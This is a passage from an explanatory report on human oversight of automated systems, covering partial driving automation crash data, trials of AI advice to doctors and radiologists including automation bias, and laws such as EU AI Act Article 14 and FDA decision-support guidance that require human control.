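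Federal data do not provide this. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use in the 30 seconds before the crash. But a manufacturer can report only the crashes it knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. The data its cars routinely sent back did not include whether an airbag had gone off.

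By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford 35. These counts are a poor measure of which system is more dangerous. Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents from data its cars had transmitted, so it probably missed far fewer than Ford did. Tesla's system may also have more users, who drive farther with it on. In 2017 the NTSB had asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report the miles driven with such systems on, which would have allowed a rough comparison of incident rates.

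American rules do not require cars to record whether partial automation was active. In the San Antonio crash, the module that should have stored this information, along with the camera images, saved nothing. In the Philadelphia crash, the car's module saved only the last two seconds before impact, so investigators could not tell when the car ahead had swerved out of the way, and they needed Ford's help to read the data. European rules require new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. NHTSA had planned to propose extra recording for partial automation but dropped the plan in 2025.

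A third crash shows why independent records matter. According to The Wall Street Journal, a Ford engineer and her husband rolled their pickup on a motorway exit in Ohio. In its first report to NHTSA, Ford relayed her account that he had tried and failed to turn off BlueCruise. Ford later said its data showed that the system had been off for at least 20 seconds and that he had fully pressed the accelerator. The data may well be right, but they come from the company whose product is in question.

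### Steering together or taking turns

BlueCruise is mainly an example of traded control, in which the person and the machine do the same task at different times, whereas in shared control they do it at the same time. In haptic shared control, a motor applies a gentle force to the steering wheel to guide the car towards the middle of the lane. The driver keeps hold of the wheel and can follow the force or push against it without switching the system off. An accelerator pedal can guide speed in the same way, by pushing back when the car gets too close to the one ahead.

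De Winter and colleagues debate one another in their paper over whether drivers should share control of the steering with the machine or hand it over. Abbink argues for shared control as long as the driver is responsible for the machine's failures, because a driver who feels what the machine is doing stays involved and can correct it at once. In one simulator experiment, the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers with shared control stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed over the steering left the road.

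De Winter replies that such failures are rare, and that shared control offers little in ordinary driving. In one study, the guiding force reduced the car's average distance from the centre of a narrow lane only from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. Participants also drove faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106. Drivers may find the force annoying when they want to steer a different way, and switch it off.

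De Winter's strongest evidence comes from a simulator study of emergency steering to avoid a pedestrian. Some drivers shared control with the machine, while for others the machine took over the steering completely. De Winter uses the results to estimate collisions in 1,000 emergencies, assuming the machine steers correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in 1%. There would be 10 collisions if the machine steered alone, compared with 55 under shared control with a strong guiding force and 228 with a weak one, because many drivers resisted a correct manoeuvre. The calculation covers only real emergencies, so it leaves out the times when a machine might swerve for no reason, which could be more common.

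Abbink accepts that a machine should act alone when there is no time for a person to respond, as with automatic braking, but thinks this has little bearing on ordinary steering. Petermeijer suggests that the choice between traded and shared control depends on how complex the surroundings are. In his view, traded control suits simple roads where the machine can give plenty of notice, and shared control suits places where the machine's limits are hard to predict. He admits this is a hypothesis. He also points out that there is little evidence that holding the wheel keeps a driver attentive.

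That gap in the evidence matters for the San Antonio crash, because shared control could have prevented it only if holding the wheel or working the pedal had made the driver look up for longer. Shared steering would have kept his hands on the wheel, but the car was already in the middle of its lane, so the system would not have applied any force. A resisting accelerator would not have pushed back either, because the car had not identified the Honda as a hazard.

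The two approaches can also overlap. BlueCruise lets drivers make small steering corrections without switching it off. According to research the NTSB cites, systems that yield more easily to the driver centre the car less precisely but keep drivers more engaged. Drivers can feel that the steering is imperfect, so they rely on it less. This works only if their hands are on the wheel, which a hands-free system doesn't require.

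### Approval in Europe and self-certification in America

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and no federal standard sets requirements for how partial automation performs or monitors the driver, so Ford did not need permission to introduce hands-free driving in 2021. NHTSA can investigate and demand a recall if it finds a defect, but usually only after crashes or complaints. The Department of Transportation's guidance on automated vehicles covers only Levels 3 to 5, although far more people drive Level 2 cars. The NTSB has asked the department to write guidelines for Level 2 as well.

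UN Regulation 171, which came into force in September 2024, covers systems that help to steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. Countries that apply it, including Britain, Japan and the members of the European Union, require these systems to be approved before sale. The manufacturer must show an approval authority that the system monitors the driver, gives escalating warnings and stops the car safely if the driver does not respond. The system must also lock out drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the system in use and report safety problems to the authority.

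The regulation at first required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but later amendments have begun to allow hands-free driving on motorways. Ford had already obtained separate permission for BlueCruise in Britain in 2023 and in a number of EU countries in 2024. Regulators can therefore approve the kind of system involved in the two American crashes. The value of approval depends on what the authority tests. The cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia would have passed a test that counted a 0.2-second glance as attention.

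Since July 2026, the European Union has also required every new car to have a camera-based or similar distraction warning, whether or not the car can steer itself. Drivers who never use partial automation therefore get the same kind of monitoring as those who do. This may make the two groups' crash rates easier to compare, because any difference would be due less to the monitoring and more to the automation.

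## Do advisory systems reduce errors? Trials in medicine and pooled studies

People choose whether to buy a car with partial automation, so a difference in crash rates may come from the buyers rather than the system. Medical researchers can often avoid this problem by randomly assigning patients or doctors to groups with or without a machine's advice. In most of these trials the doctor is free to ignore the advice, so the trials are the best available tests of advisory systems.

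### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer read hundreds of mammograms (breast X-rays) a week, nearly all from healthy women, and recall the few who need more tests. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots for the radiologist to look at again. American regulators approved it in 1998 after promising results on test images.

In the 2003 study *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancer was discovered only after a screening had found nothing. With the software, the radiologists detected the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2% without it, but they also would have recalled 23.9% of the healthy women, up from 16.9%.

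A quarter of the women in this test had cancer, compared with about five in 1,000 in ordinary screening. The software marked something on 73 of the 89 healthy mammograms. If it marked healthy mammograms as often in ordinary screening, at most one in about 160 marked mammograms would show a cancer.

Seven of 43 American facilities whose records were studied adopted the software between 1998 and 2002. Their radiologists then recalled 132 women per 1,000, up from 101, and did about a fifth more biopsies, but the number of cancers they found hardly changed (4.20 per 1,000, up from 4.15). The evidence of extra false alarms is stronger than the evidence of no benefit, because only 156 women screened with the software had cancer. The share of cancers caught rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could be a real gain or chance.

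Lehman and colleagues settled most of that doubt in 2015 with a study of more than 600,000 digital mammograms taken from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and they correctly cleared almost the same share of women without cancer with and without it.

### The Swedish MASAI trial

Newer software learns from large collections of mammograms and has done much better. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found and the workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the last results, on interval cancers, in *Interval cancer,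 sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those found after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

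Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers in 44% fewer readings, with almost no extra false alarms.

The result for interval cancers is less clear. The researchers set out to show that AI would not increase them by more than 20%, and they succeeded. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced 12% fewer interval cancers, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

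Without AI, most of the 76 extra cancers it found would probably have come to light later or never caused trouble. If all of them would have caused symptoms within two years, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers. Early detection may save a life when a cancer would have come to light later, but it leads to needless treatment when the cancer would never have caused trouble. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the trial measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis.

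MASAI tested advice together with a change in how many radiologists read each mammogram. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software sorted the mammograms automatically, but it also advised the radiologists by marking suspicious findings.

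The extra cancers may therefore be due to the marks, to closer reading of the high-risk mammograms, or to both. A trial of the marks alone would have two radiologists read every mammogram in both groups. The sorting also has a drawback that is not visible in the totals. In that comparison of versions, the one used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the screen-detected cancers, so about one in eight would have had only one reader.

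### Prescribing errors and patient harm

Prescribing software can prevent errors without preventing much harm, because many errors never injure anyone. Bates and colleagues showed this in 1998 at a Boston hospital where doctors had begun to order drugs through a computer system that suggested doses and checked for some allergies and interactions. Serious errors that nobody intercepted fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 patient-days.

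Those errors include ones that injured a patient and ones that could have but did not. Nearly all of the improvement was in the second group. Preventable injuries fell only from 4.7 to 3.9 per 1,000 patient-days, which could be chance. The study compared two periods rather than randomising, and it tested the whole ordering system rather than its alerts alone.

In 2010, Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial of a single alert about prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that makes it more likely to cause bleeding. Doctors in one group saw an alert that nearly blocked the combination. They dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the other group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs, a harm that prescription counts alone would not have shown.

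Such trials are more informative than the override rates that hospitals usually report, but they need very large samples to detect an effect on injuries. The Boston hospital originally had fewer than five preventable injuries per 1,000 patient-days.

Wrong alerts can also cause errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites an experiment in which incorrect alerts increased prescribing errors overall. It also cites a study of electrocardiograms that a machine had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

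### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose experiment Sánchez describes, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each came with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

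| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did considerably better than less experienced ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but hardly any better when it was right. Even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well these radiologists would have done alone. The AI also made errors far more often than software in clinical use does, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that experts can follow bad advice, but it is a poor guide to how often they do so at work.

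Experience gave better protection against the AI's mistakes in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with these false marks unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. With three readers in each group, though, one unusually stubborn or trusting person could change the result.

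Radiologists can also miss more cancers when AI fails to flag them. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez cites, ten British breast-screening readers working unaided caught a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed. When they used the AI, they caught 39%. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many of the AI's failures.

Part of this may have little to do with machines. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Doctors could therefore still defer to bad advice if a hospital replaced the software with a second doctor.

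### Doctors with language models

A language model may offer a whole diagnosis with reasons, which takes longer to check than a mark on a mammogram. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether such help improves diagnosis. They randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases with their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. Sánchez reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 percentage points, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own.

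The trial does not show that GPT-4 would beat a doctor in a clinic, because written cases suit a language model: somebody has already questioned the patient and chosen which facts to include. But the doctors worked from the same text, and access to the model closed little of the gap between their performance and the model's.

Later trials found more benefit. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a second trial by Goh's group, in which doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

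*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used cases based on real questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. Each of 101 doctors wrote plans for six patients, using conventional resources for two, GPT-5.4 for two and any tool they liked for two. Their plans were better when they had access to AI, but still scored lower than those of many AI systems working alone.

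This may be because doctors who used the assistant exchanged an average of only 1.8 rounds of messages with it per case and often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added everything it recommended to their own ideas, they would have scored higher than they actually did and higher than the assistant.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap. It compares each plan with a list of actions that specialists rated, and counts a missing action as an error. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might do without writing down, while a chatbot readily produces a long list. Yet the AI systems were not safe to follow blindly either. Depending on the system, following its plan as written could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and most of those severe errors were omissions too. (Doing nothing at all could have caused severe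 harm in 37%.)

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. Researchers planted serious errors in one group's suggestions for three of the six cases, while the other group's suggestions contained none. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and that those given flawed advice scored significantly lower.

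Twenty hours of training evidently didn't fully protect these doctors from bad AI advice. The training may still have helped, but the trial can't show whether it did because it included no untrained doctors. It also had no group working without AI, so it measured the effect of bad advice compared with good advice, not with no advice.

Citations are a popular remedy because they let doctors check a claim. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without the AI, so reconsidering may account for some of the gain.

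The doctors also judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer. When a doctor had been right at first and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported the AI. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random, so doctors who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. Still, a wrong answer can evidently come with a citation that looks like good evidence for it.

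### Colonoscopy with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Detection software highlights suspicious spots on the video, and the doctor decides what to do about each one. Colonoscopy is a purer test of advice than MASAI, because the same doctor examines the bowel with or without the software.

In the randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, doctors found adenomas in more patients when they used the software. In one trial of 685 patients, they found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when using it and 40.4% without it. In another trial of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Most of the extra adenomas in the first trial were small. Neither trial followed patients long enough to see whether fewer of them got bowel cancer.

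Budzyń and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors who get used to AI help become worse without it. They looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months after.

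Bainbridge argued that operators lose skills when a machine does the work for them, which would predict such a fall. But we cannot tell from the study whether this was the cause, because it compared earlier and later patients rather than randomly assigned groups, and several things besides the software may have changed between the two periods. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they could adjust only for differences they had recorded.

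Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had come to expect a prompt. A reminder might have corrected that in a day. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts. A better study would randomly assign doctors to use the software or not for a year, then test both groups without it, ideally more than once.

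How much the loss matters in practice depends on how often doctors have to work without the software. If the software is always available, a gain of 9 to 14 percentage points with it matters more than a loss of six without it. The loss matters most when the software breaks down or when a doctor moves to a hospital that doesn't have it.

### Better than the person, worse than the machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision.

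Each result is a Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results (the standard deviation). People working with a system did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but worse than the better of the person or the system alone by 0.23, a small effect.

Both results can hold because they use different baselines. The experiment by Chanda and colleagues is a good illustration, since its published counts show where the gains and losses arose. The 46 doctors made 736 decisions in all:

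| | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| AI alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| Doctors with the AI | 608 | 82.6% |
| Cases where at least one was right | 692 | 94.0% |

In 171 cases, the doctor was wrong and the AI was right. The doctors accepted the correction in 110 of them, which explains most of their improvement, and rejected it in the other 61. In another 48 cases, the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, and the doctors kept their answer in 31. They also changed six answers that both had got right to wrong ones. Compared with the AI alone, the doctors gained 31 correct answers and lost 67.

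For a person and an AI together to outperform the better of the two, the person has to be good at telling when the AI is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people alone outperformed the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from a single study show the pattern. In one, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In the other, people spotted fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The AI was right 73% of the time, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, though they did not test it.

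The kind of task mattered too. When people had to choose between set options, the combination did worse than the better partner (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did better (g = 0.19), though with only 34 results this gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. This may be because a writer can keep the good parts of a draft and replace the rest, while a person choosing between two diagnoses has to accept or reject the machine's answer whole. But the doctors in the trial by Wu and colleagues were writing open-ended plans, and they still kept too few of the good parts.

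Results vary widely around these averages, so the averages can't predict how a particular system will perform. They also include students and online workers, who may respond to advice differently than doctors do. The baseline is also slightly too demanding, because picking the better partner after seeing the results favours whichever one happened to be lucky, whereas a hospital would have to choose in advance.

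Most of the language-model trials came too late for this analysis. *AI Consilium* cites a later synthesis by Wang and colleagues, which found that doctors using a language model did better than doctors alone on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied with the model, the type of case and the study design, and the risk of bias was substantial.

Explanations and confidence ratings, though heavily studied, made no significant difference in the pooled experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues see more promise in giving the machine only the parts of a job that it does better than people. Only three of the experiments fixed such a division of labour in advance, and their average result was positive (g = 0.22) but far from significant. MASAI divided the work of mammogram screening in a similar way on a much larger scale. Software determined how many radiologists read each mammogram,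 and the radiologists decided whom to recall.

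## Laws that require human final authority

The MASAI researchers chose to leave the final decision to radiologists, but several laws and official policies now make some human control compulsory. Some require the maker to build a machine that a person can control, while others require that person to control it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or score borrowers. Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

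- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it with a button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

The last two abilities amount to final authority, and the first three are part of what a person needs for effective control. The condition about a safe state matters because stopping a machine does not always undo what it has done. For example, the cutout switches on the Boeing 737 MAX stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser but did not return it to its correct position.

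Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Software that rejects job applicants by itself could comply if a recruiter can spot its mistakes and reverse them. European data protection law is stricter in this respect. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that seriously affects them. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so advice can legally count as the decision even when a person formally has the final say.

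The requirement about automation bias is weak, since it requires only that people can "remain aware" of the tendency, and awareness helped Skitka's students with only one of the two kinds of error. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Article 14 ignores another problem, which is that people trust more accurate systems more and so find them harder to supervise. But a more accurate system also leaves fewer errors to catch. Suppose a system's errors fall from 10 in 100 decisions to one, while the share that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 30%. The errors that get through fall from 4 in 100 to 0.7, so people can be safer even though oversight has got worse.

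None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to cars, aircraft, trains or ships' equipment. The Commission only has to take it into account when it writes new rules under the laws on those products.

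### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Suppose a stadium scans 100,000 faces for banned fans, and the system wrongly matches 100 people. If a guard wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, one guard would turn away 20 innocent people. If two guards had to agree and their errors were independent, they would turn away only four (20% × 20% = 4%). But some innocent people look like a banned fan, and both guards will tend to make the same mistake about them. If the second guard confirms half of the false matches that the first confirmed, they turn away ten people. Requiring two guards to agree also means missing more banned fans. If each guard recognises 90% of true matches,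 and their errors are independent, the two together confirm only 81%.

The word "separately" is therefore important, because a guard who knows that a colleague has already confirmed a match adds little to the check. The rule also has a large exception for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which do not need the second person if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Yet a false match by the police may do more harm than one at a stadium.

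### When medical advice counts as a device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted software that advises health professionals if it meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing, must work with ordinary medical information, and must support or recommend a decision. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

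The FDA recommends that the maker meet the last condition by explaining in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm, and by having the software show which patient information is missing. The professional must also have time to use all of this information. In one of the agency's examples, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies is still a device, because the doctor cannot see the full studies or tell which ones best match the patient.

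| Software | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that two drugs interact | not a device, if the doctor can review the basis | uses known information |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and history | does not intend to enforce device rules | only one option is appropriate |
| Predicts heart trouble from smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | does not intend to enforce device rules | the doctor has time to review |
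| Predicts heart trouble within 24 hours | regulates as a device | too little time to review |
| Sounds an alarm for sepsis | regulates as a device | urgent, and gives a specific diagnosis |
| Marks suspicious spots on a mammogram | regulates as a device | analyses an image |

A maker can therefore avoid device regulation by letting a professional check the software's advice. The professional's review then substitutes for the regulator's, but the test is whether the professional can check the advice, and the FDA does not require makers to measure how often doctors do. Doctors who can check a source may still make a bad decision, as the dermatology experiment showed. Drug-interaction alerts, which doctors often override, can also fall outside the FDA's control.

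The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, was stricter about software that gives a single answer. According to NAMSA's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited Final Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software*, the agency reasoned that one answer, unlike a list of options, may lead to automation bias. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of a Senate committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions not in the statute.

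The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The agency no longer intends to enforce its device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says that such software can now count as "non-device", but the FDA still considers it a device and could reverse the enforcement policy without any change in the law.

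The FDA also changed how it considers urgency. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that urgency no longer affects whether software gives a recommendation, but still affects whether a professional can review one. A sepsis alarm is a device under both versions of the guidance.

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for revisions of this size. The change for single recommendations is a real relaxation of the rules. A doctor who sees only one recommendation has nothing to compare it with, but requiring software to list treatments that no doctor would choose would only add clutter.

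Cooley also criticises the FDA for citing only one paper on automation bias, from 2004. Far more research than that supports the existence of the bias, but the agency's claim that urgent decisions increase it is less well supported. Time pressure did not make the pathologists overturn correct judgments more often.

### Drivers, weapons and ships

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a United Nations treaty of 1968, places the duty on the driver. Every moving vehicle must have one, and the driver must "in all circumstances have his vehicle under control". This sat awkwardly with cars that steer themselves. An amendment that took effect in 2016 accepts systems that influence driving if they meet international technical rules or if the driver can override them or switch them off. Another, in force since July 2022, treats an automated driving system as satisfying the requirement for a driver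 if it complies with technical rules and with national law on its use. The treaty has thus moved from requiring a driver in control to letting countries do without one. (The United States never joined it.)

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander may exercise this judgment by deciding where and when to use a weapon that then selects its own targets.

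The department rewrote the directive in January 2023, and Breaking Defense reports that the new text added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. Senior officials generally must approve autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks can be exempt. The Patriot seems to fit that description, although its crews had little chance to exercise judgment in 2003.

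The directive also distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. But Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. An order could lift that restriction without any change to the weapon.

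The policy is also changing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending when Just Security published its article on 24 July. The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The new doctrine describes a future move from people starting each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". On the ten-level scale, that would be a shift from approval towards veto. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human remains in the loop for critical operational decisions.

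The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has been drafting a code for autonomous ships. In 2023 its working group agreed that each ship, however autonomous, should have a human master responsible for it. The master need not be on board but should have the means to intervene when necessary. Under a timetable set in June 2025, the organisation planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032.

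A master on shore needs both the power to intervene and the knowledge to use it well. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, a review of 12 articles. They report that people in a remote control room find it harder to form an accurate picture of a ship's situation, though experience helps.

### Green's and Elish's criticisms

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies and finds two flaws. First, people cannot reliably do what the policies expect, such as spotting and overriding a bad recommendation. Second, this ineffective safeguard helps to justify systems that should never have gone into use, because a government can answer complaints about a faulty algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision.

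Green proposes that an agency should first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and then provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would review this before the agency could use the system.

Green's first claim is too broad if applied to every advisory system. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled suggest that people can improve on an AI when they are better than it at the task. But Green writes about governments, which often use algorithms to predict how someone will behave, such as whether a defendant will return to court. An official who makes such predictions poorly is also a poor judge of when the algorithm is wrong. Asking for evidence is reasonable for both kinds of task, because the wording of a policy doesn't show which kind it covers.

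A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include Three Mile Island and the 2009 Air France crash, where operators had to deal with confusing machines in an emergency.

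A case in Arizona partly fits her argument. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The woman supervising it had been looking at her phone. But Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking for when the computer was driving, and federal investigators also faulted the company for supervising its test drivers poorly. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The supervisor pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, so the objection is that the law divided the blame too unevenly. The Ladbroke Grove inquiry spread the blame more widely.

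### A duty to design or a duty to watch

Both criticisms are strongest against rules that simply tell an operator to be vigilant. Vigilance is what people find hardest, and a rule of this kind identifies in advance whom to blame. A rule that requires the designer to make oversight effective is different, because a designer can test a display, lengthen a warning or add a brake. The texts divide the work as follows:

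| Text | Duty on the maker | Duty on the person in charge |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | make effective oversight possible | none directly |
| FDA guidance | enable review, or accept device regulation | none |
| Vienna Convention | none directly; its amendments refer to technical rules | keep the vehicle under control |
| Directive 3000.09 | allow appropriate human judgment | use the weapon with care and within the law |
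| Ship code, 2023 principles | provide the means to intervene | take responsibility for the ship |

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons systems requires operators to exercise control and systems to make that control possible. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the updated version still requires commanders and operators to act "with appropriate care". The Vienna Convention comes closest to placing a duty only on the operator, which leaves vehicle approval rules to ensure that control is possible.

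Article 14 partly answers Green, but how far depends on what "effectively" means in practice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. Suppose a bank's software recommends whether to grant loans. An inspector with a checklist would confirm that the staff have an override button and have completed a course on automation bias. An experimenter might slip 200 wrong recommendations into 2,000 cases and find that the staff catch only 60. The bank would then pass the checklist even though its staff missed 70% of the errors. They may catch an even smaller share in real use, where errors may be rarer and so easier to miss. Article 14 does not specify what share they must catch.

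A duty on designers can also shift back to operators. The provider may meet part of its duty by telling the organisation that uses the system what oversight to arrange. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that how closely a person followed the instructions will matter if the system causes harm. A company could write "check every recommendation carefully" for a task that allows ten seconds per case, and later blame an operator who did not. To prevent this, a regulator would have to test whether people can follow the instructions in the time they have.

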